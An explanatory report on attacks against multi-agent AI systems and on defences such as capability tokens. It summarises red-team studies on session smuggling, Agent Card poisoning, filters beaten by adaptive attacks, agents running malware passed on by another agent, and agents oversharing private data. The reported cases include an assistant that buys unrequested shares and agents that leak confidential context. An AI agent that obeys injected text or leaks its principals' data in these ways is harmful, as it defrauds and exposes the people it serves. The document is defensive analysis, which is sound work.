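The researchers tested this on 57 ambiguous flight requests. Claude Sonnet got none right when it had to guess and 72% right with the new procedure. Most of the gain came from asking questions at all, since the model reached 67% when it could ask in ordinary language. The other side always answered correctly in these tests, and the researchers did not test attacks, but an agent that has turned adversarial could give whichever answer gets its bill paid.

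Written definitions still help. If the contract defines `delivered` as "signed for by the customer", the courier firm can't bill for pallets in its depot and call it a misunderstanding. The company can define the fields that its own agents exchange, but it needs the courier firm's agreement to define the courier's fields. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, each loses the power to govern the whole system by itself.

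### Text that works as an instruction

A manipulative message can pass every check on format and values, as Unit 42 showed in its October 2025 demonstrations of agent session smuggling. Its researchers set up a financial assistant that served a user and could buy shares. When the user asked for market news, the assistant passed the request over the A2A protocol to a malicious research assistant, which slipped extra messages into the same session before returning the news. A2A allows several exchanges within a task, so these messages broke none of its rules.

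In the first demonstration, the extra messages looked like harmless clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them and gradually disclosed its earlier conversation with the user, its standing instructions, and its tools with their schemas. In the second, the research assistant presented additional steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not asked for. The user still received the expected news summary. The intermediate messages appeared in a developer screen and in the logs, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

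The buying agent is in the same position as the financial assistant whenever the courier's agent pauses a delivery to ask for more input. The courier's agent might ask a normal question, such as "What loading hours does the customer keep?" It could also use the same form to ask "Which other couriers have quoted for this route?", and the buying agent can look up the answer.

Unit 42 gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show only that the attack can work. The second demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. Unit 42 had not observed the attack in the wild. The attack exploits one agent's default trust in another, and Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself.

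It mainly recommends having a person confirm any sensitive action through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification. This would have stopped the share purchase as long as the user read the notification. It also recommends showing users what their agent is doing and checking signed Agent Cards, though signatures don't help against a trusted agent that has turned adversarial.

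Another proposal, context grounding, would fix the topic at the start of a session and end the session if the other agent strays from it. This could stop a share purchase during a session about news, but a message about new bank details fits the topic of a delivery and its invoice, so the defence would give the least protection against the fraud the company has most reason to fear.

Hostile text can also arrive before any task begins. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking in which a host agent collects other agents' Agent Cards and pastes them into its model's context. One card's description contains a malicious instruction. When a user asks for a room, the model follows it and sends the user's name, travel dates and payment card details to the attacker's address, then makes the booking as normal. Each tool call is well formed and uses a tool the host had approved.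 A valid signature doesn't make the text on a card safe, so the company should have ordinary code read the endpoint and skill list, and keep the free-text description away from any model that can act.

Even a tool's schema can steer a model. In one test by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, a malicious server copied the public schema of a file-reading tool and added one required field, and a shared note explained what to put in it. Three models filled the field with the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials. A company can defend against this by keeping its own approved copy of the schema and forbidding all other fields. When the researchers did this, their checking program blocked every call that carried the extra field.

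A message can do further damage once an agent passes it on. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* demonstrates attacks in which hostile text takes over the flow of work between agents. In the simplest, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a coordinating agent sends a browsing agent to read it. Text on the page leads the browsing agent to hand code to a third agent, which runs it. The browsing agent can't run code itself, so the attack relies on a more powerful agent accepting its output without checking it.

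In another demonstration, a security check inspected everything that came from the web, so the attacker put the instruction in the web address the user pasted in. Trail of Bits concludes that such checks belong in the software that connects the agents, where they cover every route, rather than inside a single agent. In the courier example, the payment agent's software should repeat the comparison with the quote, even though the request came from the buying agent.

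### Filters that look for instructions

Many companies put a filter in front of the model to catch injected instructions. The filter is usually a smaller language model trained on examples of attacks. These filters work well against attacks they were trained on, but much less well against an adaptive attacker, who watches how the defence responds and revises the text until it gets through.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters with an automated search. A language model wrote hostile texts and used the filter's scores to improve them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

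Malicious messages are hard to filter because they can read like legitimate ones. One successful attack was a note announcing a new company policy that required deleting a temporary file with each calendar change. A manager might well write such a note, and a filter that checks only the text cannot detect that an outsider planted this one in the data. A stricter filter would catch more of these attacks but also block more legitimate messages.

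The search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while the courier's agent would learn only how the company reacted. But the agent sends the company messages every day, which gives it hundreds of chances to experiment. The company can remove most of the benefit of experimenting by examining the courier's other messages when it blocks one, and by not telling the agent why it blocked it.

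*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) presents a filter that cut the success rate of attacks to below 1%, even when the attacks included text addressed to the filter. But the filter's developers wrote those attacks in advance and picked one at random for each test, so nobody revised an attack after it failed. When the same study used a language model to revise attacks against PromptGuard, another defence, 94% succeeded, compared with 100% against no defence.

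The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

Newer models are harder to fool even without a filter. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran attacks in 100 scenarios. In each, 16 attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts to make a model call an unrelated tool. The goals were harmless, so a model couldn't reject them merely for looking dangerous. Google's own Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. None of the other six models held out in more than 10 scenarios.

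Stronger attackers were much more successful. Within 150 attempts, attacks written by older Gemini Flash models broke Argon in none of the scenarios, while attacks written by another copy of Argon broke it in 13. A model that resists this year's attackers may therefore be vulnerable to next year's. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the separate filters around the Gemini models for these tests. In a smaller test on other scenarios, they left Google's filters on and gave the attackers 25 attempts, and the attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases.

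Filters are easy to add and stop crude attacks, so Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful. But if a filter is the only defence between a courier's note and the payment agent, a patient attacker will probably get a payment through.

### Keeping free text away from actions

The company can't ignore notes, because a driver might use one to report a damaged pallet or a broken gate. One way to use notes safely is to give them to a separate model with no tools or memory. The model only chooses a label from a fixed list, such as "nothing to do", "damage", "access problem" or "question about payment". Ordinary code rejects any other output and acts on the label alone. For "question about payment", it opens a ticket for a member of staff.

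When the model can only choose from a fixed set of labels, a hostile note can still make it choose the wrong one, and somebody might waste an hour looking into damage that never happened. But the note can't make the company change a bank account, because no label does that. Trail of Bits recommends the same restriction for what agents store in memory. In its example, a weather agent can save a user's preferred temperature unit only as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius", so the saved value can't contain an instruction. Trail of Bits also suggests that software tag each input with its origin, so that code can block text from a web page before it reaches an agent that runs programs.

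The bank account needs a firmer rule. Before a payment is sent, code compares its account number with the one on file, which only an employee who has called the courier firm on a known phone number can change. Even if an invoice persuades the buying agent, its wording can't alter the result of that comparison.

Experimental evidence supports checks of this kind. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check on the model's output in ordinary code held, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A secret is easy for code to find because the defender knows exactly what it is. The same is true of an account number or a quoted price, but not of a vague request to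 "treat this customer's deliveries as urgent".

Such a request goes to a person or has no effect, which is the drawback of this approach. The company gave the buying agent a language model to handle the unexpected, and each fixed list reduces that flexibility. The notes can also deceive staff who read them, so the rule about bank details has to apply to staff too.

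## Gaining privileges through other agents, and narrowing what is delegated

Comparing a bill with its quote protects the company only when a quote exists. Couriers pass on tolls, storage fees and customs charges that nobody can price in advance, so suppose the company lets its payment agent settle bills under €1,000 without a quote. The courier's agent sends the buying agent a bill for a €900 "pallet deposit". The account number matches the one on file, and the buying agent, which has already requested hundreds of payments to this courier, requests this one too.

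The courier's agent still has no right to order a payment. It got its bill paid by using the buying agent's right to order payments. The company can limit this kind of fraud by restricting the authority that goes with each request, so that a request no longer draws on all of the buying agent's authority.

### The confused deputy

Norman Hardy described this problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler. Customers of a commercial computing service could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the service's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

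The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. When the compiler wrote to the file the customer had named, the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Nothing in the system checked whether that permission was meant to be used on a file the customer chose. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that somebody with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority.

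Security researchers call this kind of permission "ambient authority", because it applies to everything the compiler does, no matter who asked for it. In the courier example, the buying agent and the payment agent are both deputies with ambient authority. The courier's agent chooses the payee, the amount and the reason. The buying agent then requests the payment using its standing as an internal requester, and the payment agent makes it using its access to the bank. The buying agent correctly confirms that the bill came from the courier, and the payment agent correctly confirms that the request came from the buying agent, but the company still loses €900.

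A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases and other services, is an example of ambient authority. One of its tools fetches pages of health records from a web address that the client supplies. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the tool attached its access token to every request, whatever the destination. An attacker could therefore collect the token by supplying their own address.

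### When another agent makes the request

Language models may be unusually vulnerable to confused-deputy attacks. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in agents that could run commands in a Linux terminal. The hostile command installed malware that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The command reached the agent with the terminal in three ways.

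| How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| In the user's own prompt | 17 of 18 |
| In hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| From a second agent, which had read the document | 18 of 18 |

The researchers wrote six versions of the hostile prompt and ran each up to three times, so a model that failed once in 18 tries counts as vulnerable. Results for single prompts are more informative. The best prompt sent through a second agent worked on all 18 models, while the best prompt in the document test worked on 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused every command hidden in a document, and Llama 4 also refused those in the user's prompt, but all three ran the malware when the command came from another agent.

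Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their comparison changes more than the sender. In the first two tests, the command came with suspicious wording, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew. The second agent passed on the bare command. The receiving agent also had a different job, carrying out whatever instructions the other agent sent. A cleaner test would have a person send the same bare command to the same agent. All 18 models also date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have become harder to fool with injected text in general.

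The result still matters to the company, whatever the reason, because by the time the command reached the agent that could do damage, the wording that might have given it away was gone. The payment agent is in the same position, since it carries out requests from inside the company and may never read the courier's message.

Giving models narrower tools did not reliably stop the attack, because some tools that look narrow can still run other programs. The researchers gave three of the models a single tool, ping, which checks whether the computer at a given address responds. When the hostile text came from the user or a document, all three models added the attacker's command after the address and the malware ran. When the text came through another agent, none of them ran it, because the receiving agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. The extra agent made the system safer in this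 case, the reverse of the main result. The researchers then tried a tool built on `find`, a file-search program with an option for running other programs. With this tool, all three models ran the malware, even when the hostile text came through another agent.

### Crossing from one protocol to another

An attacker can also exploit the gap between two protocols. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, calls this protocol pivoting. An agent picks up a hostile instruction through one protocol and passes it on through another as an ordinary task. Because the recipient trusts the sender, it does something it would have refused an outsider.

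The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) describes three forms of the attack. In the first, an attacker gets in through MCP and uses one agent's trust in another to gain privileges over A2A. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates another over A2A to reach tools behind MCP. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does in the other. The preprint attributes the attack to the design of the protocols, because each one's security model assumes that no other protocol runs beside it.

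Mohiuddin's work reached the press in October 2026. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports that he demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. It gives severity scores of 8 out of 10 for the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox and 2.7 for the flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7. Rapid7 fixed its flaw in September.

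These scores rate individual software flaws, so they don't show how dangerous protocol pivoting is in general. The official record of the Google flaw, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin as its finder but describes no exchange between agents. The toolbox's web client followed redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker could supply a path that sent it to an address inside the company's network, which outsiders can't normally reach. Google also assigned the 8 itself. In July, NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's page on the flaw, showed that rating but no independent score.

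Markus Vervier, of the security firm X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. That fairly describes how most of these attacks begin, but it fits the Google flaw less well, because according to MITRE's record an attacker could supply the path directly, without deceiving a model. This flaw is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since the toolbox let whoever supplied the path use its position inside the network. Google fixed it by restricting the addresses the client could reach, which works whether or not anybody notices the hostile text.

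The name matters mostly because it suggests a remedy. A company that thinks of the pallet deposit as prompt injection will look for a better filter on the courier's messages. If it thinks of the buying agent as a confused deputy, it will also ask why the agent can use its full right to request payments when it handles a forwarded bill.

### A right that travels with the request

Hardy's compiler would have been safe if the customer had given it access to a particular file instead of a file name. The customer couldn't open the billing file, so they couldn't have passed on access to it. Access given this way takes the form of a capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and gives specific rights to it.

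For the company, a capability can work like a purchase order that nobody can forge or amend. Once the update about a delivery has passed its checks, the company's booking software, which is ordinary code, sends the courier's agent a token that lets the courier firm collect up to a set sum within a set time. The courier's agent attaches the token to the invoice, and the buying agent forwards both. The payment agent pays only what the token permits, regardless of the buying agent's standing. The bill for a pallet deposit comes without a token, so the payment agent refuses it, even if the buying agent found it reasonable.

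The courier may have paid a real toll, and its agent will have no token for that either. A member of staff then has to check the bill and issue a token. The company could avoid some of this work by adding a small allowance to each token, such as a limit of €200 for a delivery quoted at €180.

The booking software passes on a capability with fewer rights than its own, which is called attenuation. Attenuation should be easy to do, and even a recipient that has turned adversarial should be unable to reverse it.

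### How a macaroon works

A macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a token that any holder can narrow by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Without the key, it is infeasible to compute the code for a new message or to work backwards from a code to the key.

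Suppose the software in front of the payment agent holds a secret key, K. When the company books the delivery, this software creates a token with the identifier T-4471 and signs it:

```text
sig0 = HMAC(K, id)
```

The identifier and sig0 form a valid token. It entitles its holder to one payment for this delivery, but to any supplier on file and for any amount. The booking software keeps it. After the delivery, at 14:30, it adds three caveats, using each signature as the key for the next:

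```text
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)

sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "supplier = courier firm")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount <= 200 euros")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "time < 14:40")
```

The booking software sends the courier's agent the identifier, the text of the three caveats and sig3. It keeps K, sig0, sig1 and sig2 out of the message. (In fact it never had K, and it didn't need it, because sig0 was enough to start narrowing.)

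When the token comes back with the invoice, the payment software recomputes the chain from K and the identifier, using the caveats as written, and compares the result with sig3. If they match, nobody has altered the caveats. The software then checks every caveat against the payment. The payee must be the courier firm, the amount must be at most €200, and the time must be before 14:40. The software must also refuse a token that contains a caveat it doesn't understand, since ignoring the caveat would widen the right.

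Suppose the courier's agent deletes the last caveat to get more time. If it leaves sig3 in place, the payment software computes a chain with only two caveats, gets sig2, and finds that it doesn't match. The agent needs sig2 but has only sig3, which is the output of HMAC with sig2 as the key, and it can't work backwards to the key. To change €200 to €2,000, it would need sig1 to compute a new sig2, and it can't recover sig1 either.

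The courier's agent can add a caveat, because it has sig3 and can compute sig4 = HMAC(sig3, caveat4). This gains it nothing. A payment has to satisfy all the caveats at once, so if R is the set of payments the original token allows and C1 to C4 are the sets that meet each caveat, the new token allows

R ∩ C1 ∩ C2 ∩ C3 ∩ C4.

An intersection can't be larger than any of the sets in it. If the agent adds "amount <= 2,000 euros", the earlier limit of €200 still applies. An honest courier firm could add a caveat to narrow the token further before passing it to a subcontractor's agent.

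### Choosing between token systems

A weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also create tokens. This is harmless when a single program in the company does all the checking. But if the courier firm and its subcontractors also had to check tokens before accepting a job, each of them could forge the company's tokens.

Biscuit tokens avoid this with public-key signatures. A holder narrows a Biscuit by adding a signed block, and anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the chain but not forge it. Biscuits also include rules in Datalog, a logic language, which can express more complicated conditions than a list of caveats. However, the tokens are larger and the cryptography is slower.

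OAuth, the most widely used system for granting access on the web, centralises delegation. In OAuth token exchange, an agent that wants to delegate part of its right sends its token to an authorisation server and asks for a narrower one. The server can refuse, so the company can apply its rules there, but every delegation needs a network request. MCP has also moved further towards OAuth. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 introduced OAuth-native authorisation. Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, argues that the revision leaves more of the enforcement to developers and the services they run.

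Two proposals from 2026 adapt these tokens to agents. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the first, the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses an ordinary signed token for a single call and a Biscuit for delegation chains, in which authority passes through several agents. The Biscuit's first block names whoever started the chain and sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that delegates adds a block with the name of the next agent, a right no wider than its own, and the purpose of the handover. The last agent can add a block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result.

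Prakash sees AIP as a complement to OAuth in MCP. OAuth can establish that the agent calling a tool may connect to it, but doesn't show which agents handed down the request or with what restrictions. In the courier example, the payment agent would learn from an AIP token that the request began with the booking software and passed through the buying agent.

The second proposal is CAPMAS, by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) of the Swiss university EPFL and the telecoms company Swisscom. It uses macaroons and automatically determines how narrow the first token should be, which the other systems leave to the developer. For example, if an employee asks, "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?", a small text model compares the question with descriptions of every privilege before any agent starts work. It picks the few that match best, such as reading project records and reading personnel records.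 A central server writes these into the macaroon, and the agents can only narrow it from there. If the database agent then mistakenly tries to delete the project, it lacks the privilege to do so.

| System | How an agent narrows a right | Who can check the token | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Asks a central server for a new token | Services that accept that server's tokens | Baseline for CAPMAS |
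| Macaroon | Adds a caveat itself | Anyone with the secret key | See CAPMAS |
| Biscuit | Adds a signed block itself | Anyone with the public key | See AIP |
| AIP | Adds a signed block that names the next agent and the purpose | Anyone with the public key | 340 to 380 bytes per handover; 0.22 milliseconds added to an MCP call |
| CAPMAS | Adds a caveat itself, within limits set by a central server | The central server | Delegation 30 times faster than token exchange, with half the delay and as little as a third of the network traffic |

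Prakash measured AIP against no authentication, while Veski and colleagues measured CAPMAS against token exchange, so the table can't show which is faster. The difference would hardly matter to most companies. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Speed matters more if thousands of agents delegate constantly through one central server. CAPMAS reduces that traffic but still sends each token to the central server for its final check.

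The security results need more caution. Prakash made 600 attempts to break AIP, in six categories, and the software rejected all of them. Rejecting the attacks in two categories, too many handovers and attempts to evade the audit trail, required the chained tokens. But Prakash designed both the protocol and the tests. Prakash also compares eleven approaches on seven properties, and AIP is the only one that has all seven. Biscuit comes next with four, and macaroons have two. The properties are sensible, but AIP was built to have them.

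In a system with over 3,100 possible operations, CAPMAS picked a complete set of privileges for more than 90% of requests and took 17 milliseconds. It granted 99.5% fewer unnecessary privileges than a system that gives agents all the user's privileges. In up to one in ten cases, an agent would presumably lack a privilege it needed, and somebody would have to add it to the token by hand. If this happened every day, staff might start approving requests for more privileges without reading them.

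Veski and colleagues also assume in their main design that the code around each agent can be trusted, although the agent's language model may go wrong. This assumption suits the company's own buying agent but not a courier's agent whose operator has decided to commit fraud, because the operator controls the code as well as the model.

The company can use a plain macaroon for the payment right, since one program both issues and checks the tokens. It would need Biscuits or AIP if several firms had to verify each other's delegations. The approach in CAPMAS is more useful where staff and agents make many unpredictable requests inside one organisation, because nobody could write the caveats for each request by hand.

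### What a narrow token still allows

The courier's agent can send an invoice for €199 against the €180 quote, and the invoice will satisfy every caveat. The company could lower the limit to €180 and keep comparing invoices with quotes, but the courier's agent could still use the token to bill for pallets that never arrived.

The limit also has to cover what a right permits in practice. If the search tool is `find`, a token for "file search only" also lets its holder start other programs. Similarly, a payment token may allow more than intended if the payment software accepts refunds, foreign currencies or split invoices that the token's caveats don't mention.

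Attenuation restricts the agent that receives the narrower token, but not the sender. Suppose the company had let the buying agent keep the original token for T-4471 and add the caveats itself. The courier's agent would hold a right to only €200, but it could ask the buying agent to "settle this one directly". The buying agent could then use the original token, which has no limit on the amount, and would again be a confused deputy. The original should therefore stay with the booking software, which has no language model to manipulate. That software becomes a more valuable target, but ordinary programmers know how to test and protect it.

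### Stolen tokens

A macaroon is normally a bearer token, so anyone who holds a copy can use it. The health-records tool in Google's toolbox leaked this kind of credential. If somebody steals the courier's token, the caveats limit the damage because the thief can use it only until 14:40, and only to pay the courier firm's own account. A thief who stole the original token could send any sum to any supplier on file, so a supplier could gain a lot from the theft.

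Short token lifetimes reduce the risk, but revoking a token before it expires requires an additional mechanism. The company can also tie a token to a particular agent by adding a caveat that requires whoever uses it to sign the request with that agent's private key. A thief who copies the token but doesn't have the key then can't use it. This doesn't stop an agent that has turned adversarial, because it still has its key and can use the token itself or sign requests for an accomplice unknown to the company.

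### Permitted acts that do harm together

A token system checks one request at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of requests. Suppose the buying agent may cancel a delivery when the courier reports a breakdown, and the courier may collect a cancellation fee of up to €50. Both rules are reasonable. But the courier's agent could report a breakdown, collect the fee, accept a new booking for the same pallets and report another breakdown an hour later. Every request would carry a valid token. To stop this, the company needs a rule that covers the whole series, such as one cancellation fee per order.

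Software flaws can combine in the same way. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three weaknesses that Cyata Security found in a server that gives agents access to Git, a system for tracking changes to code. One let an agent set up a code repository anywhere on the computer, another let it reach repositories outside the approved list, and the third let it insert extra options into a Git command. Techzine comments that each would have been much less interesting to attackers on its own. Together they let an attacker read, delete or overwrite files. If the agent also had an MCP server for ordinary files, the attacker could use the two servers to run commands. Anthropic released patches in December 2025.

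Reviewing each server separately would have missed the worst outcome in this case. But these were programming errors, so the case isn't evidence that correctly enforced permissions combine badly. Techzine recommends judging an agent's permissions as a whole. This quickly becomes difficult, because 20 tools can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A company can start with the few tools that move money, change records or send data outside, and check what each of the other tools could add to them. For example, an agent that can read data with one tool and send it outside with another could leak it.

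### Spending one budget twice

Tokens are easy to copy, and a copy is as valid as the original. Between 14:30 and 14:40, the courier's agent could submit ten invoices for €200 and attach the same token to each. The signature would be correct every time, and no single invoice would exceed the limit. The payment software has to record that it has already paid T-4471 and refuse the other nine. The HMAC chain can't detect the reuse, because using a token doesn't change it.

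Honest agents can overspend by accident. Suppose the buying agent has a token that lets it spend up to €1,000 on urgent deliveries, and it gives copies to three helper agents that work in parallel. If the payment software only checks that each helper stays under €1,000, together they can spend €3,000. A budget written into an AIP token has the same limitation unless something outside the token tracks their total spending, because adding a block to one copy doesn't change the others.

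Even a running total can fail if the software reads and updates it in separate steps. If two helpers each ask for €800 at the same moment, the software could see €1,000 available for each request and approve €1,600 in total. It has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, so that only €200 is left when it checks the second request.

The alternative is to divide the budget before the helpers start, for example into €400, €300 and €300. No combination of requests can then exceed €1,000, as long as the software also keeps a total for each share. But one helper may run out while another has money to spare. A shared total works better for the company's own payments, because every request passes through the payment software anyway. Dividing the budget makes more sense when the helpers spend it at several outside firms, where no single program receives all the requests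 in time to stop one.

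## Oversharing, and limits on where information may go

The courier's payment token expires at 14:40, but the courier firm can keep a customer's address for as long as it chooses. The company can't take back information the way it can revoke a permission, so it has to enforce any limits on information before sharing it.

Oversharing means passing on information that the recipient or the task doesn't need. A courier's agent that has turned adversarial can leak the company's data, for example by selling a month of delivery addresses to a rival wholesaler. It can also send the company information that the company shouldn't hold, such as secrets or bulk data, or get the buying agent to reveal more than a delivery requires.

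The company may never find out about a leak on the courier's side, because the data moves between systems the company can't see. A contract can forbid leaks, and giving each courier a different forwarding number for the same customer makes a leak easier to trace. Beyond that, the company's main protection is to send less data.

### How a counterpart draws information out

The courier's agent might volunteer what another customer pays for a route, then ask what the company pays other couriers. A similar approach works on people. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots instructed to collect personal details from their users. Chatbots that relied on reciprocity obtained significantly more than harmless ones did, and users considered them less risky than chatbots that asked outright. The study involved people, so it is only a hint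 about how agents would respond.

An outsider can also get private information without asking for it directly. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied an assistant that holds private records and a hostile outsider who can only interact with it in ordinary ways. In one attack, the outsider invites the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. The assistant treats this as joint work and writes private information into the document.

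One existing defence was a detailed prompt instructing the assistant to check identity and consent whenever somebody requested information. Only 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items leaked under earlier attacks, but 43.8% to 75.6% leaked under this attack and two related ones. The checks never started because the assistant did not recognise that it was dealing with a request for information. Unit 42's financial assistant had a similar weakness when it revealed its conversation by answering what appeared to be clarifying questions.

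### Data the company never wanted

Suppose the courier's agent attaches the courier's full customer list to an invoice, or includes the password to its dispatch system. The buying agent reads the message and may save parts of it to memory, while other software copies it into logs and backups. The buying company now has to protect the personal data of people it has never dealt with, and may have to find and delete every copy. If somebody later misuses the password, the buying company will be among the suspects.

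*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) cites laws that require organisations to limit even internal use and sharing of sensitive data to what is necessary. They include Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, a US health privacy law.

The size limit and the ban on unlisted fields would stop most of this, provided they are enforced before the agent reads the message. For a rejected customer list, the log should record the sender, time, size and a cryptographic fingerprint, but not the list itself.

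### Contextual integrity

The same fact can be appropriate in one message and a privacy violation in another. According to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone originally shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the rule under which it may be passed on.

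Suppose the company also sells medicines, and a customer orders insulin, which has to stay cold.

| Parameter | Delivery address | Medical order |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Buying agent | Buying agent |
| Recipient | Courier's agent | Courier's agent |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Street address | Name of the medicine |
| Rule of transmission | The courier may use it to make this delivery | The company may use it to fill the order |
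| Does the flow fit the rule? | Yes | No |

Changing one parameter, such as the recipient, can change whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information. Sharing the address becomes a violation if the courier's agent sends it to an advertising firm, and sharing the name of the medicine is appropriate if the recipient is a pharmacist who checks the order. The driver needs to know that the parcel must stay between 2 and 8 °C, but the buying agent can say this without naming insulin.

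The theory doesn't determine the norms, and people disagree about them. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the privacy labels in their benchmark. The reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a task needed a fact, and with 80.6% of the labels on who could see it.

### How often agents overshare

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical task came with 29 private fields, but the agents needed only three. Each of five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator working with a second agent. The final answer revealed an unneeded field in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of two-agent runs, but the messages between the two agents revealed one in 68.8% of runs.

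In 41.7% of all runs, information leaked into an internal message or the shared memory but not into the final answer. Checking only final answers would therefore have missed about three-fifths of the runs that leaked.

Half of these tasks had no attacker, and the rest involved hostile content or a compromised component. In messages between agents, the leakage rate was 69.3% with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one, so the agents overshared even without an attack. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that attacks push leakage well above the ordinary level, but their figures for these messages don't show this.

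The standard was strict, since any unneeded field passed between two agents of the same system counted as a leak, even if no outsider could read it. The models were also old, and even among them the leak rate for messages ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

Gupta and colleagues tested newer models in 265 workplace scenarios where all the agents were cooperative. Employees' agents had to pool facts to reach a decision, such as whether a hospital could discharge a patient. A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, 42.9% of the facts that merely seemed relevant, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task needed. The hospital stay is a detail of this last kind in the delivery instruction "leave it next door, she's in hospital until Friday".

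These rates count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would usually be lower. Still, every combination of model and system either leaked something or missed a needed fact in at least 79.6% of runs. Adding memory helped the agents gather more of what they needed, but they also shared more facts with the wrong people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, memory raised the share of restricted facts that reached someone who shouldn't have them from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions.

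A long conversation gives an agent more chances to leak private information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated dialogues between two cooperative agents running on small open models, using 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. The models that shared more of the facts needed for the task also leaked more private ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking shared about 40% of the needed facts and 4% of the private ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared about 25% and 1%.

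In the most extreme case, extending the dialogue from one turn to six tripled Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage, from about 1.6% to 4.9%. Leakage hardly changed for a larger Qwen model, and a privacy instruction held the smaller one's increase to about half. The choice of partner made little difference to the average rate, but none of the partners was trying to extract anything.

Small error rates also add up across tasks. Staab and colleagues tested six models on sequences averaging six tasks each. The models completed 68.1% to 89.5% of the individual tasks without a violation, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of the full sequences. If the buying agent had a 1% chance of a leak in each delivery, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of making 300 deliveries without one.

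*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) presents MAPLE-Bench, a benchmark of 144 cases. Each case has four working agents, one or two of them compromised, and 30 stored facts, of which the task needs seven. A compromised agent can ask for too much information, lie about what it needs and reword what it passes on.

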